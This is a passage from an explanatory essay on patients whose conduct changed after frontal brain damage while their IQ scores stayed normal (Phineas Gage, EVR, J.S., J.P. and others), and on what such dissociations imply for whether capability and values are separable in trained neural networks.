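# Brain injuries that spare intelligence but impair moral and social conduct, and what they imply for artificial neural networks

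## The question and the terms it needs

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can change how people treat others and run their own lives while their intelligence test scores stay normal. Doctors have described such patients since the nineteenth century, and the best known is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman of that time. In 1985 the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR and named the condition "acquired sociopathy". The term means a lasting change toward irresponsible, tactless or antisocial conduct in someone who behaved normally before the damage.

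The following is a rough composite of the published cases. A person in their thirties with a steady job and a long marriage has an operation to remove a brain tumor. They recover well and later score average or better on a psychologist's tests of language, attention and reasoning. Then they become unreliable at work and lose the job. They put their savings into a business with a partner friends had warned them about, and it fails. The marriage ends. They can spend hours comparing restaurants without picking one, and they tell strangers intimate things. When asked how a prudent or considerate person would act, they often give a sensible answer. Most of these details appear in two reviews of research on such patients, Schneider and Koenigs's *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017) and Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc's *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023). Real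 patients vary, and some are mainly apathetic or irritable.

Do such cases show that conduct governed by values is separate from general ability, so that a system can lose or lack the first and keep the second? The question applies to brains and to artificial neural networks, whose makers want them to be both capable and well behaved. Even for brains, the cases do not clearly show this separation. Someone who cannot keep a job or choose a restaurant has lost something that most people would count as ability, even if their intelligence test scores are normal.

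### Where the damage lies and how it happens

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the prefrontal cortex is the part of it behind the forehead. In anatomical names, ventral means toward the underside of the brain, dorsal toward the top, medial toward the midline, and lateral toward the sides. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is therefore the low, inner part, above and between the eyes, with a left and a right half. Schneider and Koenigs take it to include the lower half of the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex and the inner strip of the orbitofrontal cortex, the surface that rests on the roofs of the eye sockets, so the two names overlap. The borders are a matter of convention. Messimeris and colleagues list a partly different set of cortical areas, and researchers who use brain scanners or work with monkeys often use the name only for the inner wall.

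The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies higher up and toward the sides, matters here mainly as a contrast. In a study of 344 patients that Schneider and Koenigs cite, damage to this region and to the nearby anterior cingulate cortex was associated with poor scores on tests of executive function (the control of attention, planning and switching between tasks). However, *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists cases of acquired sociopathy that followed damage outside the vmPFC, in the dorsolateral cortex, the front of the temporal lobes and the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain.

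Except in some psychiatric surgery, nobody chooses where these lesions occur. Many come from meningiomas, tumors of the membranes around the brain, which can grow on the floor of the skull under the frontal lobes. Removing one often leaves stable damage on both sides, which is useful to researchers, but because the tumor grew slowly, other tissue may have taken over some functions before the operation. A stroke kills tissue quickly by blocking an artery. If it blocks the anterior cerebral artery, the damage is usually on one side only. An aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery wall, can burst and bleed into the region. The damage tends to be further back and may be diffuse, and the metal clip that closes the artery spoils later scans. Head injuries are the hardest to interpret because they also harm nerve fibers far from the visible wound, so a change in behavior may have little to do with the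 vmPFC.

Tumors and arteries don't follow the borders on anatomical maps. When Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) selected patients with "focal" damage for *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, they required at least 70 percent of the lesion to fall inside the frontal lobes, or outside them. A "frontal" patient could therefore have up to 30 percent of the damage elsewhere. They also note that disease tends to destroy certain regions together, so a region that plays no part in a deficit can appear responsible because it is often damaged along with the one that does. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes a man, MJ, with damage to the vmPFC on both sides and no other visible injury, and calls his case "extremely rare". The other sixteen patients in that study had damage on one side.

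### What an IQ score summarizes

A psychologist measures IQ by giving a person a set of tests, such as the Wechsler scales, and comparing the combined score with those of other people of the same age. Scores are scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

Combining such different tests makes sense because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, as Charles Spearman found in 1904. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that the psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test data and found positive correlations in every one. A single statistical factor, called g for general intelligence, captures around 40 percent of the differences between people's scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*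 gives a range of 40 to 60 percent.

In the simplest version of the model, a person's standardized score on test *i* is

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

where λ_i, the loading, expresses how strongly the test depends on g, and e_i covers everything else, including luck on the day. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If every loading were 0.63, g would account for 0.63², or 40 percent, of the variance in each test, and any two tests would correlate at 0.4.

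Nobody knows what produces g. Many psychologists treat it as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on all kinds of tests; on another view it is a result of test performance and a convenient summary of it. It also describes how people differ from one another, which is a separate matter from how an injury changes one person's mind. After an injury, a normal IQ can hide a severe loss on one test. Suppose a battery has ten equally weighted tests that all correlate at 0.4. If a patient drops by two standard deviations on one of them, overall IQ falls by only four or five points.

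The total score on a Wechsler test can hide a loss of fluid intelligence in particular, which is the ability to solve new problems where past learning helps little. The standard measure of fluid intelligence is Raven's Matrices, in which the test-taker sees a grid of geometric figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and practiced skill, such as vocabulary. Average vocabulary holds fairly steady into old age, while average performance on fluid tests declines from young or middle adulthood. Cipolotti and colleagues note that several Wechsler subtests draw on acquired knowledge, which makes the total a poor measure of fluid intelligence. Many reports of "preserved intelligence" rely on that total.

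### Dissociations, and knowing versus doing

A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability is impaired and another spared. After a sleepless night, someone may chat as easily as ever but make a mess of a tax return. The tax return is harder, so few people would conclude that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the mind. A dissociation in a patient may likewise reflect a difference in difficulty. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes an experiment by Karl Lashley on rats. Destroying more than about 15 percent of the cortex, in any part of it, disrupted a complex maze habit, whereas a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as half. The results differed because the complex habit needed more cortex, not because the two habits depended on different regions.

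A double dissociation removes most of this doubt. Suppose that one phone plays sound but no longer records it, and another records but no longer plays. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both failures, because each phone still does the job the other has lost. In the classic medical example, damage to one brain area impairs speaking more than understanding speech, and damage to another does the reverse. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, required two patients with lesions in different places and opposite patterns of loss. Even a double dissociation is evidence for separate parts, not proof. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced opposite patterns of loss in a single network that had no separate parts.

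Poor conduct with a normal IQ is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require people who lose much of their intelligence but still treat others decently.

Moral knowledge is being able to say what is right, what others expect or what will probably follow from an act. Moral conduct is what a person does. A driver can know the speed limit and still break it. EVR had learned social norms and lived by them for most of his life, as *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts, but after the operation he failed to act on them in real situations. Eslinger and Damasio contrasted him with people who have psychopathy from early life, who in their account never learn acceptable behavior. Interviews and questionnaires can test moral knowledge, but evidence of conduct comes from employment records, relatives' reports and experiments in which the patient has to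 deal with another person.

### Trained networks and two meanings of "separable"

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training begins with random weights. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures the error E between that output and the desired one, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how E would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight w then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, to w − η(∂E/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. A language model repeats this process an enormous number of times while learning to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers can deliberately lesion a trained network by disabling part of it to see what gets worse, which is called ablation. They usually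 set the output of the chosen units to zero or to its average value, the latter because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, zeros can cause disruptions of their own. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), the experimenters silenced one unit at a time and recorded the change in accuracy on each part of a grammar test. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that removing a part can put the rest of the network into states that never arose in training, so the damaged behavior may reveal little about what the part normally does.

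The word "separable" covers two claims that people often confuse. Two functions are separable by damage if a finished system can lose one and keep the other. They are separable in learning if a system can fully acquire one without acquiring the other. An adult who goes deaf can still talk, but a child born deaf has great difficulty learning to talk, so hearing and speech are much more separable by damage than in learning. The reverse can also happen, since many people learn French without learning German, but someone who speaks both may lose both after a stroke.

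Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, trained a small network to form the past tenses of 500 invented verbs, some regular and some irregular, and damaged it either before or after training. Cutting about 2.5 percent of the connections after training lowered accuracy on regular verbs to roughly 90 percent. They had to cut 80 percent before training to do equal harm. The same amount of damage did less harm before training because the lost connections did not yet store knowledge, and the network could still learn with the rest.

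Another of their manipulations, making the units respond more abruptly to their inputs, bears more closely on separability. When they made this change in the trained network, accuracy on irregular verbs fell from 100 to 30 percent while accuracy on regular verbs barely fell, which is a clear dissociation. When they made the same change before training, the network compensated and learned both kinds of verb almost as well as usual. This was a toy network with 50 units in its middle layer, and its results on verbs don't carry over to morals. But it shows that a selective loss in a trained system doesn't reveal how that system would have turned out if it had learned with the same impairment. Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *The Clue Is in the Genes . . . or Is It?*, makes the corresponding point about people: the brains of adult patients had already specialized before the damage, and that specialization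 may be a product of development, so it need not have been there at the start.

The two claims correspond to different worries about whether AI could become more capable without keeping good values. One worry is that somebody takes a finished model and removes its scruples while keeping its skills. This is separability by damage, and adults with vmPFC lesions are the natural human comparison. The other is that a system never acquires good values as developers train it to greater ability, or loses them on the way. This second worry concerns learning, and it remains after a model first appears to behave well, because developers go on training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from "post-training", the refinement of a model after its initial training on large datasets.

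The adult patients provide only weak evidence about the second worry. Their intelligence developed over decades in brains that were also learning how to treat other people, so its survival after the injury does not show whether it could have developed without that learning. The adult cases are compatible with the view that a highly capable system would have to pick up good values as it developed, but they are harder to reconcile with the view that values, once learned, are too entangled with ability for anyone to remove.

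## Single cases: Phineas Gage and the patients tested since 1985

Phineas Gage is usually the first example given of an adult whose conduct changed after a frontal injury, but the patients whom psychologists have tested since 1985, above all EVR, provide better evidence. Gage is a poor example because his doctors recorded little about his mind, intelligence tests did not exist yet, and much of what people now say about him has no source.

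### Gage's accident and his doctor's two reports

Gage, then 25, led a gang blasting rock for a railway near Cavendish, Vermont. While packing a charge into a hole on September 13, 1848, he looked over his shoulder at his men and let his tamping iron drop onto the powder. The iron struck a spark, and the explosion drove it in through his left cheek and out through the top of his head. The iron was a pointed rod 109 centimeters long and about 3 centimeters thick, and it weighed about 6 kilograms. Gage spoke within a few minutes, sat up in an ox cart for the ride to his hotel, and climbed the stairs with some help from John Harlow, the young local doctor. Harlow reported in his 1868 address, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar Through the Head*, that the wound became infected and Gage sank from delirium into a near coma. His friends had a coffin ready when Harlow opened an abscess and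 drained about a quarter of a liter of pus. Ten weeks after the accident, Gage went home to New Hampshire.

Harlow had published a first report in December 1848, mostly about Gage's survival. *Phineas among the phrenologists* (Barker, 1995) finds only one observation in it about how Gage's mind worked: his memory was perfect, but he misjudged size and money and would have refused $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. Harlow promised to say more about Gage's mental state later, but did not do so until 1868. In the meantime Henry Bigelow, a professor of surgery at Harvard, had Gage come to Boston, observed him for some weeks and declared him recovered in body and mind. Barker found 14 comments on the case in American medical journals from before 1868. Eleven relied on Bigelow, and none of those mentioned a mental deficit. So for two decades doctors cited Gage as proof that a man could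 lose a good part of his brain and keep his mind intact.

Barker argues that the two doctors' training prepared Harlow to treat a change of character as important and Bigelow to overlook it. Harlow had studied under a physiologist who took phrenology seriously, and he seems to have helped organize local lectures on it. Phrenologists believed that every character trait had its own organ in the brain and that a large organ raised a bump on the skull. In Paris, Bigelow had attended lectures by F. A. Longet, who taught that wounds to the cerebral hemispheres left intelligence unharmed.

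The famous description of Gage in Harlow's 1868 address is only about 200 words long. It covers the spring of 1849, when Gage asked for his job back. His employers had thought him their most capable foreman but refused because his mind had changed so much. He had become fitful, irreverent and foul-mouthed, he resented advice, and he kept making plans that he soon dropped for others. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". A phrenological magazine printed a similar account in 1851, so Harlow did not make this up two decades later. However, Barker thinks the magazine probably got its information from Harlow, in which case its account is not independent evidence.

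Harlow called Gage a child in his intellectual capacity and judged his intellectual faculties "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost", although people often present Gage as a man who kept his intellect and lost his character. In his 1868 address, Harlow also described Gage paying in a shop with his usual accuracy nine weeks after the accident, which is hard to reconcile with that judgment. Nobody can settle the matter, because the first practical intelligence scale appeared in 1905, long after Gage's death.

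### Which parts of the brain the iron destroyed

Nobody examined Gage's brain after he died. Years later Harlow persuaded the family to give him the skull, and researchers have tried to work out the damage from that. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and colleagues measured and X-rayed the skull, fitted a computer model of a skull and brain to it, and discarded any path for the iron that the surviving bone ruled out. According to Loring and Meador's summary in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006), the iron probably damaged the front of the orbital cortex and the front of the inner wall in both hemispheres, with a greater loss of nerve fibers on the left. That would make Gage's injury similar to those of modern patients with damage to both halves of the vmPFC.

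Peter Ratiu and colleagues disagreed in 2004. They made a detailed CT scan of the skull, fitted the iron through its openings, and concluded that the damage was confined to the left frontal lobe. The brain's position in the skull varies from person to person, so in 2012 John Van Horn and colleagues combined this scan with brain scans of 110 healthy men. They also concluded that the lost cortex was on the left, and estimated that it was about 4 percent of the total. They estimated that the iron had also cut through about 11 percent of the white matter, the fibers that connect regions of the brain. If so, regions far from the wound lost some of their connections.

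Harlow believed that the right half of the brain had escaped injury and had carried on "singly and feebly". None of these methods can show what the infection destroyed in the weeks after the accident. How typical Gage is depends partly on which side the iron damaged. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* collects 85 published cases, not including Gage's. Of the 67 men, only eight had damage confined to the left side. If Ratiu and Van Horn are right, Gage is more like these eight men than like EVR.

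### The years in Chile

Malcolm Macmillan, a psychologist who compiled the surviving records, found no evidence for most of the usual modern story, in which the accident turned Gage from a model worker into a drunken, lying, violent drifter who exhibited himself at fairs and died penniless. In the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, Macmillan points out that Gage was barely fit for a full day's farm work until June 1849 and was still physically weak in 1850. Gage had steady work from early 1851, which leaves about a year at most for showing himself in New England towns and at Barnum's American Museum in New York.

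Gage worked for a year and a half in a livery stable in New Hampshire, then spent nearly seven years in Chile looking after horses and driving stagecoaches. According to Harlow, he often drove a heavily laden coach drawn by six horses. His health failed in 1859 and he joined his family in San Francisco, where he was anxious to work again and found a job on a farm. Epileptic seizures began in February 1860, and he died that May. (Harlow gives 1861, but burial records show 1860.) His mother said that in those last few months, after the seizures had begun, he kept changing jobs and found something in each that did not suit him. Her remark is easily mistaken for a description of his whole later life.

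Macmillan also suggests where some of the false details came from. The claim that Gage was a liar may come from the adventures he invented to entertain his small nephews and nieces. Writers took other traits from patients who had radical brain surgery in the 1930s. Harlow's reports do not mention drinking or sexual behavior.

Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, examined how scientific journals describe Gage's case. He searched a large database for articles on Gage from 1994 to 2020 and found 32 he could use, then set aside seven historical overviews that compared sources. Of the remaining 25, 23 (92 percent) described a change of personality, and 13 (52 percent) described behavior like that of a psychopath, such as frequent lying or violence. Only four (16 percent) mentioned that Gage found work again and had a fairly stable life. One (4 percent) considered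 a cause other than the brain damage, that people may have shunned a disfigured man. Schleim adds that the accident and the weeks of illness could have been traumatic in themselves, and that the refusal to give Gage his job back might have provoked some of the swearing. The sample is small and Schleim calls his criteria pragmatic, but reclassifying one or two articles would not close the gap between 92 percent and 16 percent.

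The evidence that Gage recovered is limited, and Macmillan acknowledges that nobody knows how well Gage did his work in Chile. An 1861 handbook for army surgeons contains the one favorable statement about his mind, that he was in good health in 1860 "with no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena traced this statement to a doctor who had been in South America, not to Harlow by way of Bigelow, as Barker had guessed. The doctor had not known Gage before the accident, so he could not compare his mind before and after. Still, a man who could not plan or get along with anyone would hardly have lasted for years in a job that required him to feed horses, deal with passengers and keep to a timetable. Macmillan and Lena think that this fixed routine helped him recover.

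Gage most likely changed markedly in the first year after his injury and later recovered at least partly. If so, he may never have had acquired sociopathy, since the term refers to a lasting change.

### EVR and the name for his condition

EVR, an accountant, was the comptroller, or head of accounts, of a home-building company. When he was 35 his personality changed, and doctors discovered a large meningioma pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it successfully, but the operation damaged his orbital cortex and the lower part of the inner frontal wall. He went back to work after three months, then quit to go into a building partnership with a former coworker whom the company had fired, and lost all his savings. Several other employers hired him and dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him, a second marriage also ended in divorce, and he moved in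 with his parents. He later planned to drive wealthy people around the country on vacation in a motor home.

Loring and Meador also report that shaving and washing his hair could take up an entire day. Before he bought anything small, he considered the brands, the prices and the best way to buy it. He refused to part with dead houseplants, five broken television sets and bags of empty juice cans. None of this harmed anyone else, and his manners and temper remained appropriate.

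EVR's test results were good. Two years after the operation, he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a performance IQ of 108, which the Wechsler test measures with pictures, blocks and puzzles. He scored 140 on a memory scale with an average of 100. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning, and the patient must work out the new one. Patients with frontal damage often keep using the old rule, but EVR completed all six rounds with only 70 cards. His results on a long personality questionnaire were also normal.

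These results counted against him. One evaluation attributed his difficulties to emotional and psychological problems rather than brain damage, and recommended psychotherapy. In *Descartes' Error*, his 1994 book for general readers, Damasio calls the patient Elliot and recounts that he had been refused disability payments. Several professionals had found his mind intact, so he seemed lazy at best and a malingerer at worst. Malingering is unlikely, because someone faking brain damage has reason to do badly on the tests, and few people would give up their savings and two marriages to keep up the pretense. Laziness is harder to rule out from test scores alone, but he had a long record of responsible work and changed when a tumor was growing under his frontal lobes.

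In 1975, Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described several patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes. As Schneider and Koenigs recount, these patients were irritable, brash or apathetic and made bad decisions, although standard tests showed little or no intellectual loss. Blumer and Benson called this "pseudopsychopathy". Eslinger and Damasio's later term, "acquired sociopathy", referred to a psychiatric diagnosis of the time. In *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), Blair and Cipolotti explain that Damasio meant it for people who met the official criteria for sociopathic disorder after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. The criteria included recklessness about other people's safety, lack of remorse and defective planning.

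Defective planning describes EVR well, but the other two criteria describe him much less well. Loring and Meador contrast him with patients who have acquired sociopathy. They reserve the term for people whose answers about imaginary situations are as poor as their conduct, and they apply it to two patients injured in infancy who stole and assaulted others. By contrast, *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* includes EVR in a list with Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people. Because the label has been used for such different people, readers can learn little from it about what a particular patient has lost.

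### EVR's answers to social and moral problems

EVR might have behaved badly because he no longer knew how people ought to behave. Jordan Grafman, a neuropsychologist, has proposed a similar explanation, that the frontal lobes store social rules and plans and that damage makes them hard to retrieve. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio published a direct test of this explanation in 1991. They compared EVR with healthy people on five tasks about social life, which Damasio also describes in his book.

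One task measured how many courses of action EVR could think of. In one story, someone breaks their spouse's flowerpot, and the test-taker has to suggest ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. EVR came up with as many relevant suggestions as the comparison group, both before and after the examiner prompted him for more.

Another test examined whether EVR thought about consequences without being asked to. It uses stories in which someone faces a temptation, such as when a bank teller hands them too much money by mistake. The test-taker describes what the person thinks and does, and what happens next. The score depends on how often the answer takes the likely consequences into account. EVR scored higher than the comparison group.

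A third task tested whether EVR could work out how to reach a social goal. The examiner gave him the beginning and end of a story, such as someone moving to a new neighborhood and eventually having many friends there, and he had to supply the steps in between. He did this without difficulty. In a fourth task, he looked at cartoons of scenes between people and had to pick the drawing of what would most likely happen next. His score was again normal.

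The last task was a moral-dilemma interview developed by the psychologists Anne Colby and Lawrence Kohlberg. In the best-known dilemma, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The interviewer scores the test-taker's reasoning, not whether he or she approves of the theft. Kohlberg arranged such reasoning in stages, from avoiding punishment, through upholding the rules of society, to applying general principles. EVR's reasoning fell between the rules of society and general principles, which is as far as most adults get. Loring and Meador also describe his response to the case of a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the man had been forced into cannibalism to stay alive. EVR said that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat the patient, not to judge whether he deserves treatment.

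Damasio reports that EVR, after producing plenty of sensible options in one session, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. The tasks had never required him to choose. They also described each situation in words and left out the other people, whose reactions keep changing the problem in real life. Damasio pointed out these differences, which limit what the result shows. EVR could retrieve and reason about social knowledge when asked, but the same knowledge may not have come to mind when a former coworker offered him a partnership. His verbal IQ of 120 may also have helped him on the tasks, since talking well about dilemmas is partly a verbal skill.

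Even so, the result counts heavily against the idea that EVR had lost his moral knowledge. It also complicates the description of such patients as people who lose their values but keep their abilities. As far as anyone could measure, EVR kept both his intelligence and his knowledge of right and wrong. He lost the ability to settle on a reasonable course of action and follow it, and he harmed himself more than anyone else.

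### Three other patients

Other patients have had different impairments. The table compares EVR with MGS, a Vietnam War veteran; J.S., an electrical engineer; and PG, a woman who had a brain infection and happens to share Gage's initials.

| Patient | Damage | Intelligence tests | Conduct | Moral and social knowledge or responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVR | Orbital and lower inner frontal cortex on both sides, after tumor surgery | Verbal IQ 120, performance IQ 108 | Lost jobs, savings and two marriages; remained polite | Normal on five tasks |
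| MGS | Right vmPFC, from a head injury | General thinking and problem solving preserved | Demotion, three divorces, arrest for shoplifting, money given away | Less sensitive to social cues and nuances |
| J.S. | Orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and part of the left temporal lobe, from a head injury | Verbal IQ 98, performance IQ 92; probably about 123 before the injury | Assaults on staff, no remorse | Knew which acts are forbidden; missed most offensive behavior |
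| PG | Large areas of prefrontal cortex on both sides, and parts of the temporal lobes, from encephalitis | Surprisingly good | Inattentive, by turns impulsive and apathetic; socially isolated | No reaction to events that surprise healthy people |

MGS is the patient most similar to EVR. He had earned more than ten medals before his injury at the age of 20, but afterwards the army demoted him for ineptitude. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he could not keep a job or a friend, and that his probation officer took over his finances because he was handing out large sums to people on the street. Researchers examined him when he was about 50, after thirty years of failed jobs and marriages. Those years, or the war itself, may have changed him, so the lesion is not the only possible cause. A comparable patient, M.L., had damage to the right orbitofrontal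 cortex. In *Emotional impairment after right orbitofrontal lesion in a patient without cognitive deficits*, Angrilli, Palomba and colleagues found no impairment on the main neuropsychological tests, including those meant to detect frontal damage, but M.L.'s emotional responses had changed profoundly.

J.S. fits the word "sociopathy" much better than EVR does. In November 1996, at 56, he arrived at an emergency department after someone found him unconscious with a head injury. As he recovered, he threw furniture, wounded a staff member and frightened the other patients. He once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never expressed regret, and he blamed the nurses he hit for being too slow. A relative described him as a quiet, rather withdrawn man who had never been aggressive before.

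His intelligence was average after the injury but probably above average before it. Blair and Cipolotti estimated his earlier IQ at 123 from a test of reading irregularly spelled words aloud, a skill that often survives brain damage. If that is right, he lost between 25 and 31 points, or roughly two standard deviations. He did reasonably well on a hard version of Raven's Matrices, but he had great difficulty naming pictures, gave up on the card sorting test after completing three rounds, and guessed that a full pint of milk weighs seven pounds.

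Blair and Cipolotti then gave him a series of tests of social understanding over one week in July 1997. He correctly answered all 24 questions about what people in stories were thinking. When asked what they were feeling, he did well on happiness and sadness but recognized fear in only one of nine stories and anger in none of ten.

J.S. hardly distinguished moral offenses, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Even small children consider the moral offenses worse, and still wrong if no rule forbids them. J.S. knew that none of the 18 acts in one test was allowed, but he rated the breaches of convention 84 out of 90 for seriousness and the moral offenses 90. Five prison inmates without psychopathy gave the breaches of convention about 30 on average. J.S. also insisted that these breaches would be wrong even without a rule against them. In a separate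 test, he had to say which behavior in a story was out of place, for example when a man who doesn't know the family checks a crying baby's diaper. He identified one violation out of 11, whereas healthy people found about ten. When the examiners tried cruder examples, including violence and public nudity, he still found only eight out of 20.

Blair and Cipolotti conclude that J.S. could no longer anticipate other people's anger, and that this expectation normally restrains people. Their comparison patient, C.L.A., makes it harder to attribute J.S.'s violence to a general loss of mental control. C.L.A. had a verbal IQ of 96, close to J.S.'s, and failed many of the same frontal tests, but he did not behave antisocially and identified all 11 violations. He also failed the Stroop test, which requires people to name the color of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, and J.S. passed it. The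 two men therefore show a double dissociation between the Stroop test and the recognition of offensive behavior. This separates social judgment from one form of attention control, which is a much narrower ability than intelligence as a whole.

The location of J.S.'s brain damage is less clear than his behavior. The lesion almost certainly included the left amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for emotion, but a more precise scan was unusable because he moved too much. He did well on a gambling task that patients like EVR usually fail, so his problem may have been different from EVR's, even though both men have been given the same label.

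Wide brain damage can impair much more than conduct, as it did in patient PG. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage* (Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, 1994) describes her as a woman who did little on her own initiative except eat and play games. She picked up and used whatever objects were near her, whether or not she had a reason to. Brazzelli and colleagues emphasize the contrast between her relatively spared intelligence and her grossly impaired behavior. But she also had memory loss, spoke little unprompted, had trouble finding words and could not keep still. With so many impairments, her case cannot show that conduct failed while the rest of her mind was spared.

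### How far single cases go

One well-documented patient can refute a claim that something never happens. If the tests measured what they were supposed to, EVR shows that a person can have a high IQ and reason normally about moral problems, yet be unable to manage a decent life. Finding more intelligent people who behave sensibly would not change that.

A single case cannot show how common the pattern is. Doctors tend to write up patients who surprise them, so a patient who has the same lesion and goes back to work as before is less likely to be reported. Collecting more cases does not solve this. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* covers 85 cases from articles published up to April 2018, but it selected patients because they behaved antisocially, wherever the damage was, so it cannot show what proportion of people with damage to the vmPFC change in this way. It calls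 the number of well-documented cases surprisingly small, and many of its own entries give little detail. For four patients, the evidence of sociopathy consists of the same short phrase about severe deficits in social conduct, judgment and planning.

Some published patients behaved well despite large frontal lesions. K.M. fractured his skull at 16, developed epilepsy, and became so violent that his neighbors feared him. When he was 27, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes on both sides. According to Loring and Meador, his IQ rose from 83 to 94, although the second test was an easier version without a vocabulary section. His temper improved more clearly. Six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village, and he served in the army until he had a seizure. The psychologist Donald Hebb, who studied him, concluded that scarred and overactive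 tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. Other patients who behave badly after an injury may also be suffering from what remains of the damaged area.

The effects of vmPFC damage may depend on the patient's sex and which side is damaged. Daniel Tranel and colleagues compared four closely matched patients with damage to the vmPFC on one side. The man with right-sided damage and the woman with left-sided damage developed acquired sociopathy, while the man with left-sided damage and the woman with right-sided damage did not. With one person in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it shows that a conclusion drawn from one patient can be wrong for another.

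Researchers also have difficulty finding out what a patient was like before the injury. Hardly anyone has taken a personality test beforehand, so researchers rely on relatives, who may remember the earlier person as better than he was or blame the injury for a marriage that was already failing. For J.S., they had one relative's description. Official records are more reliable, so MGS's medals and EVR's career are better evidence than general praise. Even EVR's case is not a perfect before-and-after comparison, because his personality had begun to change before the operation.

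Some of the 85 published cases are doubtful for this reason. The inclusion criteria required patients to have been normal before the damage, yet one man injured at 53 had, according to his entry, avoided school from an early age and was known in his birthplace as "the Failure". Another man behaved normally for the first years after his accident and began to steal only when his wife left him and he began keeping bad company.

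Researchers can reduce these problems by studying groups of patients selected for their lesion rather than their behavior. Schneider and Koenigs cite work of this kind by Joseph Barrash and colleagues on patients with damage to both sides of the vmPFC. The changes they repeatedly found included blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions, socially inappropriate behavior and a lack of insight. Theft and violence are not among them, which suggests that EVR is more typical of these patients than J.S. is.

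## Injuries in infancy and childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn how people treat one another before a tumor damaged his frontal lobes, and his good answers to moral problems may have drawn on those years. Someone injured as a baby has to learn language, arithmetic, manners, and right from wrong with the damage already in place. If such a child grows up with normal intelligence but never learns to treat others decently, then intelligence and decent conduct must be at least partly separable in learning. Early injuries are the closest human parallel to an artificial network that acquires its skills and values during the same training, but very few well-documented cases exist.

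### J.P., the first well-studied case

In 1948 the psychiatrist Spafford Ackerly and the psychologist Arthur Benton described J.P., a man from Louisville, Kentucky, whom Ackerly continued to see for the rest of J.P.'s life. J.P. weighed more than 11 pounds at birth, and the doctor used instruments to deliver him after 22 hours of labor. He walked and talked by the age of one. At two and a half he began to wander off, sometimes a mile from home, with no fear of getting lost. His father whipped him for it, but this made no difference. His manners toward adults were so elaborate that his first-grade teacher started a letter congratulating his parents, but that same year he defecated in a paint bucket at school.

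As a teenager J.P. stole cars, usually ones with the key in the ignition. He drove in whatever direction the car was facing until the fuel ran out, then phoned his parents to fetch him. Police arrested him 12 times between the ages of 19 and 31, never for violence. He found jobs easily but rarely kept one for more than a few months.

His IQ was 90 at the age of 11 and 97 at 20, and a psychologist put it at 105 when he was in his forties. He did very well at a small private school where he had his own tutors. But when he was 13, an examiner rated his planning below that of an average seven-year-old. As an adult he took the card sorting test twice, and both times he sorted all 128 cards by shape, whatever the examiner told him.

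In 1933 a surgeon opened J.P.'s skull and found the right prefrontal lobe missing and the left one partly destroyed. His brain was examined after he died in 1977, but nobody published the results. Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022), in *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, discovered the examination and tracked down witnesses, photographs and a film of it. They concluded that bleeding at birth, most likely caused by the delivery instruments, had ruined much of both frontal lobes. This makes the other suspected cause, a fall at the age of four, unlikely. They also saw shrinkage in structures that serve memory, and they allow that temporal lobe damage may have contributed to his social problems. The brain is lost, so they relied on the photographs and film.

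J.P. knew the rules he broke. Ackerly and Benton wrote that he had an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract, and at 23 he sent home a message urging someone to obey his father "or he'll be just like me". Benjamin and colleagues suggest that he had learned such things by rote and was incapable of moral reasoning. But the many tests they list do not include an interview about moral problems, so they had to infer this from his behavior.

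### G.K. and M.H.

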